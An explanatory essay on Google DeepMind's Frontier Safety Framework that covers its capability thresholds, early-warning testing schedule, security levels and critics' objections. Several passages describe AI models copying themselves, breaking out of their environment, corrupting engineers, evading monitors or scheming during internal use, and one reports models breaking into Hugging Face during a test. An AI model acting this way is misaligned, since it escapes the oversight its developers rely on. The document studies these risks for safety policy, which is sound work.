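Google published only a short rationale for each level, but a simple example shows how the method works. A criminal who preys on small firms with out-of-date software might scan the internet for a computer with a known flaw, break in, encrypt the firm's records and demand money. Google pointed out that people with limited expertise can already carry out harmful attacks on such targets, so a model that merely explained the method would add little. The criminal's main constraint is time, because each attack takes him hours. A model that could do the whole job without him would remove this constraint, since he could run a thousand copies at once. The critical capability on this path is therefore full automation, which Google made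 the threshold for "Cyber autonomy level 1".

The method is not exact, because someone had to judge how much additional harm was too much. Suppose an attack takes a criminal ten hours and a model can do nine hours of the work. The criminal can now attack ten times as many firms in the same time, although the model has not fully automated the attack. Google could have put the threshold at that point instead of at full automation.

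Few people know how to shut down a power grid, so an amateur who wants to do it is held back more by a lack of skill than by a lack of time. Google therefore set a second cyber level at the point where a model could make up for the missing skill.

### The seven levels

| Domain | Level | What the model could do | Google's reason for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy 1 | Acquire resources by itself and use them to run and maintain more copies of itself on rented hardware | It could do harm in many ways and expand without running short of resources, and would be especially hard to stop with well-equipped people behind it |
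| Biosecurity | Bio amateur enablement 1 | Significantly help a non-expert to develop a known biological threat, compared with other means | Many such threats are beyond amateurs because they lack knowledge, which a model could supply |
| Biosecurity | Bio expert enablement 1 | Significantly help someone with a PhD or more to develop a new biological threat that could cause a high-severity incident | Very few agents can do exceptional harm, and new or enhanced ones would make a very severe attack or accident more likely |
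| Cybersecurity | Cyber autonomy 1 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations | Attacks would become much cheaper, and attackers could launch them on a large scale |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber enablement 1 | Enable an amateur to carry out a sophisticated and severe attack, such as one that disrupts critical national infrastructure | Such attacks now take great expertise and effort, and a model could get amateurs past the difficult steps |
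| Machine learning R&D | Machine learning R&D 1 | Significantly speed up AI research at a leading laboratory if widely used there, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, or speed up other research groups comparably | Malicious actors could use the model to develop cutting-edge AI of their own |
| Machine learning R&D | Machine learning R&D 2 | Fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour | Anyone with enough computing power could soon have systems more powerful than those at the other levels |

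Biosecurity has two levels because the same model can help an amateur far more than an expert. Explanations of standard laboratory methods might greatly expand what an amateur can do, but a professional virologist already knows those methods. To help the virologist, a model would have to contribute something close to original research. Only the expert level's rationale mentions accidents, which can happen without a malicious user.

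Google numbered its capabilities and its safeguards separately. A level 1 capability therefore does not correspond to level 1 safeguards, as Stein-Perlman (2024) pointed out in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*.

### Why AI research is different

At the five levels in autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity, a model could take part directly in harming people. Faster AI research is dangerous indirectly, through the models it produces. Google acknowledges this in its rationale for the first research level, where it says misuse would become more likely if AI models had by then reached capabilities like those at the other levels.

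Algorithmic progress means finding methods that get more out of the same computing power. If a model tripled the pace of this progress, a laboratory would make a year's worth in four months. People would still direct the work, and the laboratory would still need chips and time for its experiments.

At the second research level, people are no longer necessary, and Google warned of "hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities". In exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, because the systems doing the research keep improving. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time for any number of doublings then never exceeds

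12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months.

No real process could follow this curve to the end, because shortages of chips or electricity would slow it down. But even a few steps along it could take a model from below the other thresholds to far above them before anyone had prepared safeguards.

The research levels also concern an ability that AI companies want, since a model that triples the pace of research would be among a company's most valuable tools. By contrast, a company has no commercial reason to build a model that helps amateurs make pathogens, and would lose little by blocking such help.

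For this reason, Google's description of the domain as a misuse risk fits poorly. Dragan and colleagues named runaway AI progress as one of their two worries about this domain, but in the framework's table the harm at both levels comes from misuse. In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) welcomed the domain but found the misuse scenario odd. He hoped that Google would have the sense not to release such a model, if only for ordinary business reasons. If he is right, the greater danger comes from Google's own use of the model.

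Stein-Perlman had asked whether "deployment" in the framework included use inside the company. In the discussion under his post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, a Google DeepMind employee replied that it normally meant external release, but that machine learning R&D and many of the other CCLs would require thinking about internal use. So Google had been right to include machine learning R&D, but had not yet worked out how to manage it inside the company, where it was most likely to matter.

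*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites policies from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon that cover risks from AI systems improving AI.

### What Google left out

Google kept some of the nine dangerous capabilities from the 2023 paper and changed others. Cyber-offence and AI development each became a domain with two levels. It narrowed weapons acquisition to biological weapons. It didn't give long-horizon planning its own level, but described the autonomy domain as including acting "over long time horizons".

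The framework included self-proliferation as Autonomy 1 but left out its most alarming part. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* began its definition with a model breaking out of its environment, perhaps by corrupting an engineer, and exploiting weaknesses in the systems that monitored it. A model at Autonomy 1 only has to obtain resources, rent hardware and keep its copies running.

The framework sets no level for deception, situational awareness, persuasion or political strategy. Google's focus on misuse explains why situational awareness is missing. The 2023 researchers had listed it mainly because it would help a misaligned system evade oversight, and a human attacker gains little from a model that can detect when it is being tested. The focus on misuse explains the absence of deception less clearly, because fraudsters can use that capability too.

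The focus on misuse doesn't explain why the framework left out persuasion, since propagandists and recruiters for violent groups could clearly use a very persuasive model. Mowshowitz called persuasion "the obviously missing category" and found the omission strange because Google DeepMind had tested Gemini 1.5 for it. He presumed that Google would correct this. A reader commented on his review that persuasion should not be a priority, because research, autonomy and cyber capabilities were much more likely to enable extreme risks over the next few years. The reader guessed that Google DeepMind's safety team thought the same.

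That is a reasonable argument about what to do first, but Google did not make it in version 1.0. Shah and Farquhar (2026) recount in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google added a domain for harmful manipulation in version 3.0.

Models still did not reliably refuse to manipulate people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never did so on the extreme topics, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, even without tricks to get round its safeguards. The test measured willingness to persuade, not whether Gemini's arguments would have changed anybody's mind. But if a future Gemini were dangerously persuasive and just as willing, its refusals would give very little protection.

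Google also deferred chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, for which it already had separate tests. OpenAI's framework covered them together with biological weapons. Mowshowitz thought biological weapons were by far the scariest of the four, because of how the harm can scale and because AI could probably help more with them, but he still wanted Google to check the others. He also found nothing in version 1.0 about unforeseen dangers, and wanted developers to search for dangerous abilities in general, not just test for those on their lists.

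### Misuse before misalignment

The framework's largest omission was misaligned AI. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) had treated misuse and misalignment as two routes to the same disasters, but Google built version 1.0 around misuse and left misalignment for later.

The choice is most visible in the autonomy domain. In a footnote, Google defined autonomy as "the potential misuse of AI models" that can act flexibly over long periods. Its rationale for the autonomy level concerns people who misuse or support such a model, even though a model that earns money, rents servers and copies itself closely resembles the classic picture of an AI system out of control.

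This framing matters much more for the safeguards than for the tests. A test for Autonomy 1 has to show whether the model can rent a server and start a copy of itself, regardless of who might later want it to. Google can filter a criminal's requests and close his account, but those measures would not stop a model that starts copying itself while helping a Google engineer with ordinary work.

In the LessWrong discussion, a Google DeepMind employee conceded that the safeguards for released models were aimed only at misuse. The employee said the developers had begun with deliberate misuse because it "seemed more likely to us to appear first", and that protection against misaligned AI would need more work.

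There is a good case for this order, because misuse requires only a capable model and a person with bad intentions, and there are already plenty of such people. To cause a catastrophe on its own initiative, a model would need the ability, some tendency to use it, and enough skill to get past the people watching it. Rohin Shah, one of the framework's developers, still thought in December 2025 that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely, according to the summary of his interview with Rob Wiblin.

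Mowshowitz agreed that misaligned models would probably not be a threat for a while, but was less sure than Google seemed to be. He wanted the company to check now, or at least to specify how it would check as part of its autonomy tests. He also distrusted Google's wording, which listed misaligned AI as one additional risk among several, as if models were aligned unless something specific went wrong. He thought models would be misaligned by default and that developers would have to work to align them.

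Stein-Perlman's objection was more about where a model is used than about timing. He was more worried that a model would scheme and escape while a laboratory was using it internally to develop AI, where rules about public release would not apply.

These objections are strong because safeguards against misalignment might take years to develop, so Google would have to start before the danger arrived, even if misuse came first. The gap between misuse and misalignment also turned out to be short. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test without a criminal directing them.

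Google soon changed its position and added a section on misalignment in version 2.0, released in February 2025. Shah and Farquhar say it was the first company to include one in such a framework. They also consider misalignment distinct from autonomy and automated AI research, despite some overlap. On that view, the autonomy and research levels in version 1.0 were not a substitute for addressing misalignment directly.

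### Were the thresholds too high?

Stein-Perlman thought Google had chosen good categories and captured the right dimensions of risk within each, but the thresholds seemed high to him. He thought six of the seven levels would each be a really big deal for a model to reach, even by ordinary standards, and about four would be a big deal for existential risk.

He did not name the exception. It may have been Cyber autonomy 1, which Mowshowitz also rated as less extreme than the others. Mowshowitz asked whether he was looking at the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they command, and went through the levels one by one. He compared several of them with OpenAI's framework, which graded risks up to "critical":

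- **Autonomy 1** was "a five alarm fire", and matched an ability OpenAI called critical, at which a developer should stop training the model.
- **The first biosecurity level** was very close to OpenAI's critical level for weapons of mass destruction, and probably another such emergency if the model got into the wrong hands.
- **Cyber autonomy 1** fell between OpenAI's "medium" and "high", although he thought it should count as at least high.
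- **Cyber enablement 1** was an emergency by definition, since it meant an amateur could successfully attack critical infrastructure.
- **Machine learning R&D 2** was "the singularity", the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow.

The comparison is useful, but the two companies' levels served different purposes. Google intended its tests to give warning some way before a model reached a CCL, so that it could act before then. A high threshold with an early warning could work well. But OpenAI also had lower levels beneath "critical", while Google had only the warning. Mowshowitz also thought OpenAI's critical thresholds were too high, so he did not count the resemblance in Google's favor.

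Stein-Perlman conceded that nobody could say whether the thresholds were too high without knowing which safeguards went with them, and Google had not decided that. Two companies could choose the same threshold for biological weapons, but one might protect all its models so well that neither thieves nor ordinary users could extract dangerous help, while the other relied on a simple filter. A model just below the threshold might then be safe at the first company and dangerous at the second.

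This makes the charge hard to prove, but it also means Google could not show its thresholds were low enough. Version 1.0 did describe Google's basic level of protection as industry-standard security, together with safety fine-tuning and filters against general misuse. The practical question is whether those protections were enough for a model slightly weaker than the ones in the table.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion worried that the name "Level 1" hinted that Google would not require substantially better safeguards at any lower level. The commenter guessed that existing defences against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, were too weak for a model slightly below the biosecurity levels. Mowshowitz seems to have had a similar worry. He wanted considerably stronger security than the basic level even for models that had not reached any CCL, and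 he wanted models at the first levels to have the highest grade of security and not be released.

This is the best version of the criticism because it identifies which models the framework might miss. Neither critic had test results to support it, though, and Google was free to add safeguards earlier than the framework required. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it continued to apply safeguards before models reached specific CCLs.

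In version 3.1, Google later added Tracked Capability Levels below the CCLs, for harm that is significant but less than severe. Frontier Risk welcomed them because earlier versions had tied the requirements for safeguards mainly to CCLs, and the new levels would start the process sooner. The change supports the critics' view that CCLs alone left too much uncovered, though it doesn't prove that the original CCLs were too high for severe harm.

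### The lack of measurable criteria

The dispute would have been easier to settle if Google had defined its levels more precisely. Three of the seven definitions use the word "significantly", but Google did not explain it or define "severe" or "limited security posture". The only number is the threefold increase in algorithmic progress, which Google gave as an example.

The definition in version 1.0 doesn't specify which kind of study should determine whether models help amateurs "significantly". A reader could conclude from the biology study of written procedures in the 2026 CSIS guide that models already did, and from the laboratory trial in the same guide that they did not.

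Another difficulty is that Google did not specify in version 1.0 whether the "other means" in "compared to other means" included rival AI models. If the other means are textbooks and search engines, Google can measure its model's help against a fairly stable baseline. If they include rival models, the baseline rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger one, and a very dangerous model might stay below the threshold because criminals could get the same help elsewhere. In version 3.1, Google listed the capabilities of other publicly available models among the things it would consider when deciding whether a release's remaining risk was acceptable.

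Even the threefold figure is hard to apply. To know that a model has tripled the pace of progress, a laboratory has to know how fast it would have gone without the model, which it can't observe directly. It could give the model to some teams and withhold it from others, but faster programming by a few teams might do little for the whole laboratory if everyone is waiting for chips. The definition also concerns what would happen if the model were widely used, so Google would have to make the estimate before it had the best evidence. By 2026, Google had decided that it might use information about its own research progress as well as formal tests, because it did not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into such research.

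Stein-Perlman noted that Google did not explain how it would turn the levels into concrete warning signs. Mowshowitz also found no risk modelling in the document, though he acknowledged that Google DeepMind had described its tests in a separate paper.

Google admitted much of this, listing "greater precision in risk modeling" first among its planned improvements. But setting precise numbers this early could also have misled the company. If Google had fixed a pass mark for biological risk in 2024 and the test had turned out to be a poor guide to real danger, it might have wrongly concluded that a model was safe.

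Vague definitions let whoever applies them decide what counts, and in version 1.0 that was Google. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said that choosing capability thresholds was a very consequential question that would need input from broader society, including governments. Frontier Risk reviewed version 3.1 and found that Google still had not explained how "significant" harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons differed from "severe" harm. It also thought Google could better justify the levels it had chosen.

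## How was the early warning testing supposed to work?

Google had described its seven CCLs only in words, so it relied on its "early warning evaluations" to tell when a model was getting close to one. A model triggers the warning by passing these tests.

For the CCL about amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, an early warning test might be to break into a small practice network, which is much easier than shutting down a power grid. A model that succeeded would not have reached the CCL, but Google would know that it had to prepare.

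### The rule

Google wrote that it was "aiming" to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute, a measure of training scale, and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. According to a footnote, the tests had to be easy enough for Google to be confident that a model would pass them before it came within a safety buffer of the CCL, defined as a sixfold rise in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning.

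The schedule and the buffer depend on each other. A model that fails the tests should still be more than a sixfold rise away from the CCL, so Google can scale up sixfold and test again before any model reaches the CCL. Dragan and colleagues' blog post described the aim as testing often enough "that we have notice" before a model reaches a threshold.

A failed test is therefore also evidence about models that Google has not yet trained. A California bill sponsored by state senator Scott Wiener would have required companies to evaluate the dangers of models before training them. Albergotti wrote that Google's framework was the first he had seen that might make compliance possible.

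### Effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is an incomplete guide to what the model can do, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of calculation. Effective compute also accounts for these improvements. If a laboratory doubles its compute and finds a way to get the same result with a third of the calculation, its effective compute rises sixfold.

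Google defined effective compute as a single metric that combines model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute using "scaling laws". These are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predict how much a model improves as it grows or learns from more data. Google cautioned that effective compute is not directly related to model size, but roughly estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger.

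Google did not show its working, but published research on scaling leads to nearly the same figure. The calculation needed for training is roughly

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of learned numbers in the model and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data. The 6 in this formula is a constant and has nothing to do with the sixfold rule. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), researchers trained over 400 models of different sizes and found that a developer should increase N and D in equal proportion. If both grow by a factor of k, compute grows by k². A sixfold rise in compute therefore makes the model √6, or about 2.45, times larger.

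That is close to the top of Google's range. The bottom of the range makes sense if better algorithms supply part of the rise. For example, if they account for a factor of 1.5, the remaining factor is 4, and the model only doubles in size.

The square root comes from the shape of the scaling law, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examines. The law predicts a model's error, L, as

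L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. For a fixed compute budget C, the model size that gives the lowest error is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). In experiments, α and β are roughly equal, so the exponent is about one half.

Model size alone would have been a bad basis for the testing schedule. To check their result, the 2022 researchers trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but was trained on four times as much data, and it did better on a wide range of tasks. Some developers now train small models on far more data than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Effective compute can reflect improvements like these that don't show up in a parameter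 count.

How long a sixfold rise in effective compute takes depends on the growth estimate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year and that better algorithms double effective compute every eight months. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of about 4 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 11.3 a year, and a sixfold rise takes about nine months. Stein-Perlman quotes a higher estimate from Anthropic's policy, a factor of about 35 a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a sixfold rise takes about six months.

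### How much notice the buffer gives

Suppose a CCL lies at 100 units of effective compute, and Google tests each time effective compute rises sixfold. With a sixfold buffer, a model must be able to pass the tests by the time it reaches 100/6, or about 16.7 units. In this example, models start to pass at exactly that point.

| Google tests at | Model fails at | Model first passes at | Rise left before the CCL |
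|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 36 units | 6 | 36 | 2.8-fold |
| 2.7, 16.2 and 97.2 units | 2.7 and 16.2 | 97.2 | 1.03-fold |

Google detects the danger in time on both schedules, but if effective compute grows 11.3 times a year, the first schedule leaves about five months to prepare and the second about four days. Google could not pick the better schedule because it did not know where on the scale the CCL lay.

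A buffer equal to the interval between tests thus guarantees only that one test will fall inside it. To guarantee time for preparation too, Google would have to widen the buffer. If building safeguards took as long as a threefold rise in effective compute, the buffer would have to be 18-fold (6 × 3), and models would have to start passing at about 5.6 units. Even with unlucky timing, such as a failure at 5.5 units and a pass at 33, Google would still have a threefold rise left in which to build the safeguards.

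The wording of version 1.0 allowed this. Google promised an "adequate" buffer, and *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* summarises the requirement as a buffer of "at least" sixfold. But the size of an adequate buffer depends on how long the safeguards take to implement, which Google did not estimate. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a later model report, Google described its alert thresholds as "significantly below" the CCLs, again without giving a figure.

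The nine months is also an average across generations of models. A single training run can go through its last sixfold rise in compute much faster. A 120-day run that uses the same computing power every day reaches a sixth of its final compute on day 20 and covers the rest in 100 days. A company that tested only finished models could use up most of its buffer in a single run.

### Whether capability rises smoothly

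To set a pass mark, Google had to estimate what a model could do while still a sixfold rise away from a CCL. Google had no model that had reached a CCL, so it would have had to extrapolate from weaker ones.

Suppose a test is scored out of 100 and Google thinks a score of 60 corresponds to the CCL. The last sixfold rise in effective compute added 15 points, so Google sets the pass mark at 45. If the next sixfold rise adds 30 points instead, a model that failed with 44 will score 74 at the next test. It will already be past the CCL without any warning, even though Google tested on schedule.

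The method therefore depends on progress being fairly regular. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes this assumption explicitly, calls it "approximate continuity", and reviews the evidence for it. The evidence is good for broad measures of ability. One study it cites predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, from experiments with a twentieth of the compute. Another found that results on broad benchmarks were predictable over a tenfold rise in compute, but with errors of up to 20 points. An error of 20 points would exceed the gap between the pass mark and the CCL in the example above.

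Individual tasks are harder to predict, and CCLs concern particular abilities. The 2023 paper on extreme risks had already listed emergence as a limitation of such forecasts. The Google DeepMind researchers looked for cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. They found only a few, including GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a reasoning task chosen to trip up language models. In both cases, training compute had risen roughly tenfold or more. A company testing at every sixfold rise would run at least one test within any tenfold range, so it might have caught such a jump partway through.

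Some sudden jumps may also come from how researchers score the tests. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task in about 11% of attempts. At 95% per step, it completes about 60%. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look like a leap if testers record only complete successes, which is a reason to give partial credit. The researchers conceded, however, that real-world outcomes often depend on complete success, and that it is unclear whether anyone can predict it from partial scores.

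They assumed steady progress only in relation to compute, data and research effort, not over time. This distinction matters most for the machine learning R&D domain. If a model tripled the pace of algorithmic progress, as in Google's example for the first research level, effective compute would grow about 90 times a year on the estimates above. A sixfold rise would then take under five months instead of nine.

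The evidence makes sixfold steps look reasonable for general ability but rather optimistic for any single dangerous skill. The researchers wrote that less predictable progress calls for wider safety margins. In version 1.0, Google stated the same minimum buffer for all seven CCLs, although it had no obvious reason to expect progress in hacking and virology to be equally predictable.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

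Testers also have to get the model to perform as well as it can, which researchers call *elicitation*. If testers give the model only a question, when an attacker would also give it tools and several attempts, its score will be too low and the warning will come late.

A simple test can badly underrate a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites 2024 work by Glazunov and Brand, who raised performance on a set of cybersecurity tests by up to 20 times with techniques that included giving the model tools and having it reason step by step. This result can't be compared directly with the sixfold buffer, because a score 20 times higher does not mean 20 times the effective compute.

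Even a modest shortfall in elicitation could use up the buffer. If the CCL is at 100 units, as before, weak elicitation might mean that models only start to pass at 33.3 units instead of 16.7. If Google then tested at 5.5, 33 and 198 units, the model would fail the first two tests and pass the third, at almost twice the level of the CCL.

Google had left its elicitation methods to future work, and in 2025 its researchers were still unsure how much effort was enough. Testers can always find another way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear point at which to stop. The researchers considered having testers put in more effort than an attacker probably would, but thought this was likely to be too conservative and a poor use of time. Someone who stole a model and spent several months on a specific aim might therefore still get more out of it than the testers had.

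Attackers can also use techniques discovered after the test. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Even with GPT-2, it is difficult to rule out that later advances in scaffolding will make a system dangerous, so developers who rely on a model's weakness need a large margin of safety. Google's buffer therefore had to cover the gap between tests, the testers' mistakes, and techniques that other people invented later.

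### Gains that come after training

Fine-tuning usually takes little computing power, so it can improve a model considerably while barely changing its effective compute, at least as measured by training scale. Google used the three-month rule to address this.

Three months is quite strict at the average rate of improvement. The estimate in Anthropic's policy combines 4.2-fold annual growth in compute with 2.8-fold growth from better algorithms, which leaves a factor of about three a year for improvements after training. At that pace, three months of these improvements equal only a 1.3-fold rise in effective compute. But improvements arrive unevenly, and one new technique might bring a year's worth at once.

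It was also unclear which models the rule covered. Albergotti took it to mean Google would retest a model after fine-tuning it for three months. Stein-Perlman complained that Google had written nothing about testing models already in use, whose abilities can grow as people find better prompts and scaffolding. A Google DeepMind employee replied on LessWrong that the phrase about fine-tuning progress was meant to cover this too, and apologised for the poor wording. That is a much better rule, but it appeared in a forum comment, not in the framework.

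Longer reasoning at run time causes a similar difficulty. Many recent models can work on a problem for longer before answering, and they often do better as a result. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes experiments in which researchers could train game-playing systems with less compute and keep the same playing strength by using more compute during play. A model that can reason for longer has no single level of ability, because its performance depends on how much compute the user pays for.

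In the earlier example, a model at 16.2 units fails the warning tests. If a new way of reasoning at run time improved performance as much as a sevenfold rise in training compute, the same model would perform like one at 113 units, which is past the CCL. The sixfold rule would not require Google to retest it, and the three-month rule might not require a retest for almost three months. The Google DeepMind researchers said it would be "potentially destabilizing" if outsiders discovered such a technique and could apply it to models already on the market.

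Google's later changes suggest that it took these difficulties seriously. In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google dropped both numbers, which were the only figures outsiders could have used to check how often it tested. It said instead that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities, and that it would seek to give models suitable scaffolding during the tests. By version 3.1, in April 2026, Google had added run-time computation to what testers should provide. It also decided whether to reassess a new version of a model based largely on whether it had meaningful new capabilities, a test that tracks what a model can do more closely than training compute does.

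### The missing tests and pass marks

Version 1.0 does not name any early warning tests or give a pass mark for any of the seven CCLs. Google wrote that it "will define" the tests. It already had candidates among the Gemini 1.0 tests it had reported in *Gemini* (2023), but it did not say which of them it would use. Albergotti, who had read several of the laboratory's papers, inferred that AI models would help evaluate new models, and hoped to learn how.

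The vague wording of the CCLs made such tests hard to design. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper adds that testers need substitutes for the real task, because they cannot ethically let an amateur try to build a biological weapon. They can ask the model multiple-choice questions, have experts grade its written answers, give an AI agent practical tasks, or run trials in which people attempt something difficult with the model's help.

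The choice of test affects the timetable as well as the accuracy. A company can rerun a multiple-choice test on every new model at little cost. A trial with human participants may give a better idea of how much the model helps, but if it takes two months, the model under development may be much closer to the CCL by the time the results arrive.

Google had good reason to keep the exact questions private, but it could have published the type of test and the score that would trigger a warning. Version 1.0 also doesn't give a formula for effective compute or its value for any existing model. Without these, outsiders could not work out when a test was due, or whether a model that failed one was a sixfold increase in effective compute away from danger.

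## What would Google have done when a warning test was passed?

When a model passed a set of early warning evaluations, Google would "formulate a response plan" based on its analysis of the CCL and the test results. It would also consider how it meant to use the model and any further risks the review had found. Google did not say who would write the plan, when it would be due, or what it had to contain.

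In their blog post, Dragan and colleagues instead wrote of "applying a mitigation plan" after a passed test, as if the plan would already exist. Version 1.0 also opens with a list of the core parts of responsible capability scaling, including preparing such plans in advance. But Google published no plans in May 2024 and listed them as future work, so after a passed test its staff might first have had to decide which safeguards the model needed. On the unluckier testing schedule in the earlier example, they would have had about four days before the model reached the CCL.

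### Putting a model on hold

Google recognised that a model might pass the tests before suitable safeguards were ready. In that case Google "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as more precise warning tests. This was to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security, and that Google did not release a model at a CCL without appropriate safeguards against misuse.

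Whether Google would need to pause release or training depends mostly on which of these two aims it hasn't met. If only the safeguards against misuse are missing, it can keep the model in-house and continue training it. If the security is missing, Google would have to stop training before the model reached the CCL, because a thief can copy the weights from Google's servers even if the model is never released. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison of three companies' policies, gives similar reasons for halting development.

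The option of "additional protocols" gives Google much more freedom, since it could respond to a passed warning test with another test and pause nothing. Suppose a CCL is at 100 units of effective compute and a model passes a rough warning test at 36. Google then designs a more precise test, which models pass only from 60 units onwards. The model fails it, and Google carries on training. If the new test is accurate, this is sensible, because the first warning came earlier than necessary. But on the growth estimates used earlier, only about two and a half months are left before the CCL at 60 units, compared with five at 36. If the security still isn't ready, Google faces the same choice with less time. Version 1.0 doesn't limit how often Google could respond with another test.

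The word "appropriate" is an even bigger loophole. Google had not decided which safeguards were appropriate for any CCL, so nobody outside the company could have shown that it had broken the rule.

Readers interpreted the passage very differently. In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, Mowshowitz described it as a promise to halt development and deployment if a model reached a CCL before the safeguards were in place. The wording is looser than that, but it also applies earlier, once a model passes the warning tests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it under conditions for halting, alongside Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms for pausing. A commenter on the August 2024 summary by Shah and colleagues called Google's promise of an unspecified response "a baseline of zero".

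The commenter was right about the response plan, because almost any document would have counted as one. The hold clause has some value, because Google at least used it to identify two situations it intended to prevent.

### The five security levels

Google's stated reason for protecting model weights was that anyone who obtained them might be able to remove the safeguards and use the dangerous capabilities. RAND, an American research organisation, adds that a thief avoids the cost of training, a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra (RAND, 2024). The thief would still need to know or work out the model's architecture and pay for the computing power to run it, which RAND puts at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

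Google described five levels of protection for weights and compared the upper four with a scale that RAND had developed.

| Google's level | Main measures | Approximate RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Ordinary industry practice, such as multi-factor logins, basic access controls and red-team tests | None stated |
| 1: Controlled access | Well-kept lists of who has access, locked-down storage, an unforgeable record of each model's origin, and separation of models in development from those in products | 3 |
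| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can open the raw weights alone, unless there is a business need | 3 to 4 |
| 3: High-trust developer environments | Staff can reach models only through tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging | 4 |
| 4: Advanced protection | People generally cannot reach the weights, even by acting together, and specialised hardware protects the model while it runs | 5 |

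RAND's levels run from 1 to 5 and describe the attackers that a company could withstand. A company at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can stop crime syndicates or disloyal insiders, according to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines level 5 as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers, whose expertise may be years ahead of anything public.

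Google worked from RAND's 2023 interim report because the final report came out about two weeks after the framework. RAND based the final report partly on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. In it, RAND also thanks Vijay Bolina, who contributed to Google's framework.

Most of Google's measures limit what its own employees can do with the weights. This is less disruptive than it sounds because, as RAND points out, most uses of a model do not require free access to its full weights, and a company can instead give people an interface that lets them use the model but makes copying it difficult. A few researchers do need the weights, and Google's level 3 protects against theft by them or by someone who has taken over their accounts. Level 4 requires much more engineering, including separate groups of computers for training and running the most valuable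 models, and AI chips that shield a model from the rest of the machine.

Stein-Perlman was disappointed to learn Google rated its existing security as level 0. In *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, he wrote that everyone praised Google's security and he had assumed it was already around level 2 or 3. He also complained that the levels were mostly about developers' access to weights, when much else mattered too.

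A senior Google DeepMind employee answered him in the discussion below the post. This was almost certainly Rohin Shah, since another comment there attributes one of the answers to "Rohin". Shah said that Google had left many of RAND's measures out of the table because it already used them. He gave advanced red-teaming and an insider-threat programme as examples from RAND's level 3, but added that he did not personally know the details.

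This is a good answer to the suggestion that Google's security was poor, but it also means that the table shows little about how good the security was. Google gave no RAND equivalent for level 0, so readers could not tell how far the company was from level 1. The speaker in *Security* estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing RAND's level 2 and moving towards level 3, but stressed that no laboratory publishes this information. If the estimate fits Google, the company was slightly below its own level 1.

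Mowshowitz considered which security level in the table he would want for a model like Gemini 1.5 Pro. He called level 0 "utterly bonkers", although the major laboratories seemed to be there, and said he would accept level 2 for now. He saw no real point in Google reaching level 3 if rivals with similar models stayed at level 0. His reasoning makes sense for a model with close equivalents elsewhere, because a thief can go to the least protected company, but it would not apply if Google were the first to build a model at a CCL.

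Stein-Perlman also objected that some individuals could access the weights on their own at every level except the highest. Almost a year earlier, Anthropic had said it was introducing two-party control, which prevents anyone from doing this alone, though he noted that it had not announced that it had succeeded. Shah doubted that Anthropic had meant to claim so much, because a company that rents computers from a cloud provider has to trust the provider not to look at its models. Cryptography could in principle remove the need for trust, but at great expense. Shah's reply weakens the comparison with Anthropic but doesn't explain why Google would wait until level 4. Stein-Perlman thought the number of people with access mattered less than whether any of them could email the weights to somebody else.

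### The four deployment levels

Google set out a second scale for safeguards against misuse of a released model.

| Level | What Google would do |
|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Train the model to behave safely, and filter out general misuse and harmful behaviour |
| 1: Mitigations targeting the critical capability | Use the industry's usual safeguards against misuse of the specific capability, and have red teams check them from time to time |
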